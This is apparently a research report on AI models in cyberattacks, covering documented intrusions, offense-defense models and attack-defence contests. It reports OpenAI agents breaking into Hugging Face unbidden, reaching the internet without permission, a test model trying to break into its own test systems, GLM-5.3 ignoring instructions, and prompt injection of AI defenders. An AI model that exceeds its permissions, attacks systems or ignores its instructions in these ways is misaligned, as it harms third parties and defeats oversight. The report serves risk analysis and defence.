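| Malware in Ukraine, 2025 | Qwen (open-weight, hosted) | wrote commands for the malware | Google Threat Intelligence Group | strong: the malware itself |
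| Companies hacked from Addis Ababa | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 (closed) | supplied much of the skill | OALABS Research | strong: attacker's files |
| Zero-day exploit, May 2026 | unknown | helped find and exploit a flaw | Google Threat Intelligence Group | none: only AI use inferred |
| Hacker in Zhuhai, May 2026 | DeepSeek (open-weight, hosted) | ran the attacks that failed | Unit 42 | strong: attacker's files |
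| Taiwan's government, July 2026 | unknown | most of the attack | Dream, as told by Lee | none |
| Chinese state-linked groups, 2026 | DeepSeek and others (open-weight, access unclear) | routine tasks and malware | TeamT5, as told by Bloomberg | moderate at best |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's internal model and GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | the whole attack | OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues | strong: developer's logs |

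The evidence firmly identifies the model in five of the eight cases. Attackers used closed models in three of those and open-weight models through a company's service in the other two. None of the eight cases provides good evidence that an attacker ran a downloaded copy. No documented intrusion has yet been confirmed to involve the loss of control that comes with publishing weights, which is what worries critics most.

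### Why closed models dominate the record

Nobody could repeat Anthropic's study of banned accounts for people who run GLM-5.3 on their own computers. Counting published cases will therefore make closed models look more popular with criminals than they are, even if every report is accurate.

When hackers use an open-weight model through a company's service, they leave logs, but outsiders rarely learn what is in them. Lee says the companies behind Chinese models don't report criminal use of their products. DeepSeek may have records of everything the hacker in Zhuhai asked its model to do, but the public learned about him from Unit 42.

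Commercial interests also affect what gets published. AI companies look vigilant when they report foiling an attack, and security companies get attention for discovering the first attack of a new kind. Nobody gains much from reporting that they investigated a break-in and couldn't tell whether AI was involved.

How much the silence about private copies is worth depends on how often investigators would notice one. Suppose that in each successful intrusion with a downloaded model, there is a probability *d* that somebody identifies the model and publishes the finding. The chance that none of *N* such intrusions becomes public is then:

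(1 − *d*)^*N*

If *d* were 50%, five intrusions would be enough to push this chance below 5%, so the silence would mean there had been very few. It would take 29 intrusions if *d* were 10%, and 299 if it were 1%.

The true value of *d* is probably low. Google had the zero-day exploit but couldn't name the model. Dream studied the Taiwan attack closely and couldn't either, and TeamT5 sometimes failed too. The public record is therefore compatible with dozens, perhaps hundreds, of successful intrusions using private copies. It is evidence against a large wave of such attacks, because some of the attackers would have been careless, and against very destructive ones, which people would notice anyway.

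The habits of known attackers suggest that the number of hidden cases isn't enormous. The hacker in Zhuhai could have downloaded DeepSeek but sent his requests to the company instead. The man in Addis Ababa used two closed American models, and Xanthorox's sellers advertised that they hosted their own model but didn't. These people seem to have cared more about convenience than about who might be watching. More careful attackers may behave differently, and investigators are least likely to catch them.

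### What investigators can find without a developer's logs

The Hugging Face break-in suggests that victims may struggle to identify the kind of model behind an attack by themselves. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not whether the model was closed or open-weight, even though it had a detailed log, specialist help and unusual expertise in AI. OpenAI had a security alert on its own systems on 19 July, connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, and made this public on 21 July.

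If a criminal had run the same attack with a private copy of the model, no one would have made such an announcement, and Hugging Face might still not know which model the criminal used.

Victims can at least tell that an attacker used an AI agent, because agents act very fast and often in parallel. The style of an exploit's code can also be a clue, as it was for Google, although attackers can easily have a model rewrite the code. Malware that contacts an online model gives investigators more evidence, because it has to specify where to send its requests.

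The best evidence so far has come from attackers' own mistakes, as in the Addis Ababa case. In the Zhuhai case, the AI agent made the mistake by exposing its operator's whole working directory to the internet, including his target lists and session logs. Unit 42 points out that this evidence would not have existed if he had worked by hand. Autonomous agents may therefore make attackers easier to catch for a while, but better models will presumably make fewer such mistakes.

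Investigators could also send details of an attack to the main closed developers and ask whether any had seen matching activity. OpenAI was able to answer such a question for Unit 42. If every developer said no, it would be more likely that the attackers had used a private copy of a model. This method would work poorly against attackers who hide behind pooled accounts, and it would depend on Chinese companies answering too.

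### The most capable attack came from the frontier

On ability, the documented intrusions support the comparison reading, in which frontier systems matter more because they can do more harm. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. In Zhuhai, DeepSeek tried to use publicly known flaws and failed to break into any machines.

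This isn't a fair comparison of the two kinds of model. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards, and hundreds of its agents worked together using an unusually large amount of computing. Few criminals could afford that much computing. The cost of the attack isn't public, but Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of model access, which OpenAI gave them, just to investigate it. The hacker in Zhuhai had an older, cheaper model and far fewer resources.

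Axios reported that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Gated access can't prevent such accidents because they happen before anyone outside the company has the model. A government that takes the comparison reading seriously would have to look at how developers contain models in their own labs.

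The ranking is less clear for harm than for ability. OpenAI's agents were looking for information about a test and had no use for ransom money or stolen identities. The attackers in Taiwan took thousands of personnel records with a model that may have been much weaker. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it could also stop its agents and lock away the internal model's weights, but nobody can do either with a criminal's private copy of a model.

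### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

On 22 July, the day after OpenAI disclosed its role, Epoch AI argued that the attack shouldn't have surprised people who followed the published tests. AISI had found that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over its whole simulated company network. Irregular had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol discovered several zero-days in real products, including widely used software and mobile devices. Epoch's index of hacking ability showed both models far above the earlier trend.

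Epoch relied on results published before the attack, from tests of much the same skills that the agents later used. The argument is still easier to make in hindsight. Epoch claims only that people should have expected frontier models to be capable of such an attack, and it accepts that the details would have been hard to predict.

There had also been signs that a model might attack a company without being told to. Epoch mentions an earlier AISI test in which a model given an impossible task tried to get into the systems running the test and set off a security alert. At OpenAI, one team had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission in late May, more than a month before the attack. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant the team's observations were, and the company restarted its hacking tests a few days later.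 OpenAI has since accepted that some of these early signals could have led to a faster response.

Epoch also wrote in July that open-weight models did not yet have this level of ability. If they reached it, Epoch expected many more attacks as sophisticated as the one on Hugging Face. A month later, OpenAI wrote that many other models, including open ones, would soon have comparable abilities. With a lag of four to seven months from July, open-weight models would reach this level between November 2026 and February 2027. Epoch warned that the latest frontier models had broken with the earlier trend, which makes such estimates unreliable. GLM-5.3 had difficulty with Irregular's long attacks, so the later date seems more likely.

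An open-weight model with that ability might also attack without anyone asking it to. AsiaOne reports that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests by Irregular. OpenAI did not know at first that its own agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, even though it had their logs. Someone who runs a downloaded model on a rented server may keep no logs and may never find out what it did.

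## Who gains more from each step in capability

A model that is better at finding flaws eventually reaches both attackers and defenders. The lag determines who gets it first, but one side may still gain more once both have it. Garfinkel and Dafoe studied this question in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), years before AI models could break into networks by themselves. They concluded that when both sides put more effort into finding software flaws, attackers should gain at first and defenders later.

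### Why attackers may gain first

Garfinkel and Dafoe compare defence to a wall along a border. A wall along half the border does little good because an invader can go around it, as Germany went around France's Maginot Line in 1940. Building the second half closes the gap, so it adds much more protection than the first half did.

Their model of software flaws works in a similar way. A program has N flaws, of which attackers find A and defenders find D, each at random. Attackers have a zero-day when they find a flaw that the defenders missed, so the number they can expect is:

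zero-days = A × (1 − D/N)

Suppose the program has 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, attackers will have about nine zero-days, because defenders will probably have found only one of those 10. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that finding flaws does defenders little good because the two sides so rarely find the same ones. If each side finds 50, attackers will have about 25 zero-days. The number then falls to about nine when each side finds 90, and to zero when both find everything.

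In the model, a better search tool has the same effect as more effort, so AI should move both sides along this curve. Garfinkel and Dafoe still thought the short-term effect of automation was ambiguous. Two automated tools might be more likely than two people to find the same flaws, which would help defenders. In the long run, Garfinkel and Dafoe expected defenders to have a decisive advantage if defenders could find most flaws faster than developers add new ones.

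Some programs probably have more flaws left to find than others. Mythos Preview at first found only one real flaw in curl, which may have few left. Firefox probably has more, since GLM-5.3 found another useful flaw there months after Mozilla's search.

### When fixes don't reach everyone

Garfinkel and Dafoe treat a flaw as closed once defenders find it, even if some users never install a fix. A simple extension of their model, with invented numbers, illustrates how much this assumption matters.

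Let *d* be the share of flaws that defenders find, *a* the share that attackers find independently, and *u* the share of systems that fixes reach. An opening is a flaw that attackers know about and that still exists on a given system. The average system then has this many:

openings = N × a × (1 − d × u)

The table uses a program with 100 flaws.

| Stage | Defenders find | Attackers find | Openings if all systems get fixes | If half do | If none do |
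|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new model | 50% | 30% | 15 | 22.5 | 30 |
| Only defenders have it | 90% | 30% | 3 | 16.5 | 30 |
| Attackers have it too | 90% | 70% | 7 | 38.5 | 70 |

The defenders' lead is 20 percentage points both before the new model and after attackers get it. Openings fall from 15 to 7 if every system gets the fixes, but rise from 22.5 to 38.5 if only half do. With these numbers, defenders are better off only if fixes reach more than five-sixths of systems.

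A constant lead therefore doesn't guarantee constant protection. Organisations also differ widely from the average. Those that install every fix go from 15 openings to 7, while those that install none go from 30 to 70.

The head start is still useful. If attackers got the new model while defenders kept their old one, the average system would have 52.5 openings instead of 38.5 when half get fixes. But the fall to 16.5 lasts only until attackers catch up.

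### What the model leaves out

The calculation assumes that attackers find every flaw themselves, but a published fix can lead them to one. In the worst case, they can exploit every flaw with a published fix. If half of systems get fixes, the average number of openings then starts at 40 and rises to 48 when only defenders have the new AI model. The defenders' search would leave organisations that don't install fixes worse off even before attackers had a better model.

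The model also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, but if they use similar AI models, they may find many of the same flaws. If defenders found everything attackers find, systems that get every fix would have no openings, but the average number of openings when half of systems get fixes would still rise from 15 to 35. Anthropic has seen more overlap between different finders, but the overlap is unlikely to be complete. AISI tested its own systems with several frontier models and found that the models had different strengths.

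Developers also keep adding flaws. If a program gains 10 flaws a week and each lasts 20 weeks, it will have about 200 at any time. If AI helps developers write more code and so doubles the number of new flaws each week, but also halves the time each one lasts, the total stays at about 200. If the number of new flaws doubles but each one lasts as long as before, the total rises to about 400.

Two theoretical studies model flaws as a queue. In an example from *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), AI quadruples the rates at which flaws are found and attacked, and the expected number of open flaws rises substantially if defenders don't also use AI. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) adds that defenders with fixed resources can withstand a faster influx of attackers if they divide those resources well. The rates in both studies' examples are assumed, so the results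 don't show which side is ahead in practice.

Finally, the model covers only software flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks that rely on deceiving people for later work.

### What each side has in its favour

Zhang questions whether releasing open-weight models helps defenders, because attackers need only one way in while defenders have to close them all. With the numbers above, even if defenders find 99 of the 100 flaws and every system gets the fixes, attackers who find 70% of flaws have a 70% chance of knowing about the last one.

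Once an attacker is inside a network, though, the same reasoning helps the defenders, who may need to notice only one step. AISI's simulated attack has 32 steps. If security staff had a 5% chance of noticing each one, they would notice most attackers before the end:

1 − 0.95^32 ≈ 0.81

This helps only if someone is watching and can respond in time.

Failure also sets attackers back less than defenders, because attackers can run the model again. Defenders often have to deal with other people's failures. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) points out that a model can write a plausible but false bug report in seconds, while experts may spend hours or days checking it. The paper also cites research on attackers who hide new flaws in code they submit to a project as a fix. In that research, the attack cost about a thousandth as much as defending against it, and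 automated defences detected only around 62% of attempts.

Defenders have to keep their services running, so they need tools they can trust. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there is no standard way to check the quality of AI tools, which makes them difficult to adopt in critical sectors. Attackers don't have this problem. An AI defender can also become a target, because an attacker may plant text that the AI mistakes for instructions.

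Defenders have the advantage of knowing their own systems. They can read private source code, look up how their network is laid out and practise attacks on a copy. AISI practised on a copy with the same defences as its live systems, and every model it used found something worth fixing. An organisation can therefore benefit even without access to the strongest model. The advantage is smaller for open-source programs, because attackers can read that code too.

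Knowing about a flaw doesn't tell defenders whether anyone will exploit it. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defenders should therefore build their own attacking agents to predict which flaws real attackers are most likely to exploit. These predictions would help a hospital with hundreds of uninstalled fixes decide which to install first.

Defenders can usually try a new closed model before attackers do. They can also make their gains last in a way attackers cannot, because permanently removing a flaw takes away most of the value of any exploit for it.

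None of these arguments gives the size of the advantage it describes. Zhang cites a poll in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term. The poll measured opinion and dates from 2025, before either side had models like Mythos Preview.

### Tests with obstacles and defenders

Most published hacking scores measure attack alone. On AISI's undefended networks, for example, models pay no penalty for setting off alerts.

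More realistic conditions can lower the scores a lot, even when nobody is defending. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models five attempts at each task. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 59% of tasks that involved one vulnerable machine. It scored 37% on multi-machine networks, most of which included secure machines, and 13% when it had to take over one machine to reach another. The researchers write that no model got past up-to-date web filters, but their results table shows one success in three for three of the models. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones would presumably score higher.

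Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 contests in which AI agents attacked and defended at the same time. In each contest, two teams received identical vulnerable machines. Each team had one agent to protect its own machine and another to attack its opponent's. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4. Defenders had full control of their machines, while attackers started with only their target's address.

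| Result | Share of the 46 teams |
|---|---|
| Attacker got in | 28.3% |
| Defender fixed at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defender fixed a flaw and kept the service fully running | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and no attacker got in | 15.2% |

Under the loosest standard, defenders did much better than attackers, by a margin too large to put down to chance. Under the two stricter standards, there was no significant difference between the sides. They may still have differed, because the results on the strictest standard are compatible with anything from a four-point advantage for defenders to a 30-point advantage for attackers.

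The standards also measure different things. Attackers failed to get into 33 of the 46 machines, but only seven defenders met the strictest standard, which means many machines went unbreached without a complete defence. Each contest lasted 15 minutes, probably too short for longer attacks, and people sometimes had to redirect the agents.

The contests show how easily a defender can harm its own side. Defending agents often interrupted their own service by changing settings unrelated to the flaw. In eight of the eleven contests that had a winner, neither team captured any of the files that earned points for attacking, and the team whose service stayed up longer won.

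### How much a defender slows the attack

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) used larger networks and a stronger model. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked two simulated networks for an hour at a time, with and without an AI defender. The table gives the results when Opus 4.6 was also the defender.

| Network | No defender | Defender on one machine | Defender in control of every machine |
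|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 targets captured | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 | 18 to 21 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Protecting one machine achieved little because the attacker could use a similar one nearby, but protecting all of them stopped the attack and cost less than $3 per network. This fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's comparison with a wall.

The zero for the larger network overstates the defender's success, because the defender had made every server unreachable and the score counted only what the attacker captured. A hospital that protected itself this way would have shut down its own systems. The defence would also have failed the stricter standards in the earlier contests.

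Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues then used two professional training exercises. The defender had administrators' passwords, full documentation and 30 minutes to prepare. In the exercise that imitated a company's network, an attacker facing no defender took about four hours to take over 11 of the 13 machines it found. It used only default or reused passwords and ordinary administration tools, and exploited no software flaws. When there was a defender, the attacker took over six machines in 12 hours, but it still gained control of the system that manages users' accounts. The defender had changed many passwords but left the default ones on the monitoring system.

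The other exercise simulated a healthcare provider and a government agency. Without a defender, the attacker took over both organisations in sessions totalling about 48 hours. When a defender was added, it noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later, and the attacker took over nothing in almost seven hours.

These results are encouraging for defenders, but each defended exercise ran only once with each model. A real hospital also won't know to start preparing 30 minutes before an attack.

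The researchers also tried a much weaker model, alias2-mini, which can run on an organisation's own hardware. On the simulated networks, it captured nothing when attacking, but when defending it protected as many targets as Opus 4.6 did. In the company exercise, it noticed the intruder in about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for Opus 4.6, but it left important default passwords unchanged and later locked itself out. The attacker gained control of 11 machines, as many as it had with no defender. In the healthcare exercise, alias2-mini lost nothing, mainly because the network already had strong passwords and limits on repeated login attempts.

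The tests suggest that a defender doesn't always need a model as strong as the attacker's. A weaker one may be enough for routine protection of a familiar network, or where basic security is already good. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which sells alias2-mini, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but they also report the model's failures in detail.

### Organisations that attackers used to ignore

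Murphy and Stone argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) that debates about the overall balance between attackers and defenders overlook trailing-edge organisations, which may lose even if AI helps the largest companies more than it helps attackers.

Many UK businesses lack basic security measures. In a government survey cited by Murphy and Stone, only 32% had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% required two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

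Murphy and Stone think many of these organisations have avoided serious attacks because attackers had better uses for their time. Suppose a criminal has a 5% chance of getting $20,000 from a small clinic, so an attempt is worth $1,000 on average. If the attempt takes $2,000 worth of skilled work, the criminal will leave the clinic alone. But if AI cuts the cost to $500, the clinic becomes a worthwhile target even though its security hasn't changed.

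AI can lower this cost by doing work that used to need constant human attention, and it lets less skilled people attempt attacks. It may also make attackers harder to identify, because investigators often rely on people's habits, such as their working hours and the code they reuse. If so, fear of arrest will deter fewer attackers.

In the illustrative model, the number of openings at an organisation that rarely installs fixes rises from 30 to 70. If more people are also looking for a way in, its chance of an intrusion could rise by more than it would from either change alone.

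The 2017 breach of Equifax, a credit-reporting company, shows that an organisation can know its weaknesses and still not fix them. In March, Equifax learned of a critical flaw in software it used. Its staff installed the fix within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through that application in May and stayed for 76 days, stealing records on about 148 million Americans. An internal audit years earlier had found eight weaknesses in how the company managed fixes, and its recommendations included automated patching and an accurate list of the company's systems.

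AI might well have found Equifax's forgotten application. Murphy and Stone expect AI to help organisations keep track of their software, spot suspicious activity and review new code. But Equifax would still have had to buy such a tool, connect it to its old systems and act on the results. It had already failed to carry out simpler recommendations.

### Why better defences arrive late

Murphy and Stone expect some defensive gains to spread more easily than others. AI can review code in much the same way for many companies, because most use a limited number of programming languages. But every company's network is different, so a monitoring tool needs costly adjustment for each one. Trailing-edge organisations have the least money and staff for this.

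Murphy and Stone also doubted that writing fixes faster would help much. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, says developers fix about 97% of the flaws it reports before the team publishes them. Project Glasswing has since shown that volunteer developers can be much slower, so faster repair may help open-source software more than Murphy and Stone expected, though it doesn't help organisations that don't install the fixes.

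Many organisations increase their security spending only after an attack. If AI leads to attacks on many of them at once, they will have to compete for the same few specialists. They also have too little reason to spend in advance, because much of the harm falls on others, such as a clinic's patients when someone steals their records.

Using more AI could even create new risks for these organisations. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) presents an economic model of companies that use AI without adequate controls. A more capable system makes a successful breach more damaging, so such a company may be better off using less AI as the technology improves. In the model, this problem disappears once the company has adequate controls.

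Some trailing-edge organisations can benefit more easily by using products and services that other companies secure. Murphy and Stone acknowledge that people who use Apple's devices or Google's infrastructure get some of the protection those companies pay for. A clinic that keeps its records with a well-run online service can get fixes without installing anything. This won't help with software written specially for the clinic, or with staff who reuse passwords.

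Their prediction of a dramatic rise in attacks is hard to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI was contributing to faster and larger attacks, but that its effect on how often they happen was unknown. Recorded attacks may also have increased because defenders have become better at detecting them.

### Conditions that favour each side

The same improvement in AI can help defenders in one place and attackers in another.

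| Condition | Better for defenders | Better for attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the software | few remain and developers add them slowly | many remain or new code keeps adding them |
| Installing fixes | nearly every system gets them quickly | many systems get them late or never |
| Discoveries | both sides find mostly the same flaws | attackers find flaws that defenders miss |
| Monitoring | someone notices intruders and can shut them out | nobody is watching |
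| Passwords | strong, and different for each system | reused or left at factory settings |
| Interruptions | the service can stop briefly for repairs | the service has to keep running |

A hospital may keep its patient records on an online service whose owner searches the code for flaws with the best models and installs fixes within hours, while its scanner runs software that the manufacturer stopped updating years ago. A stronger model would probably make the records service safer and the scanner more dangerous. If the two share a network, an attacker who takes over the scanner may find a password there that gives access to the records. Separating them could therefore protect the hospital more than access to a better model would.
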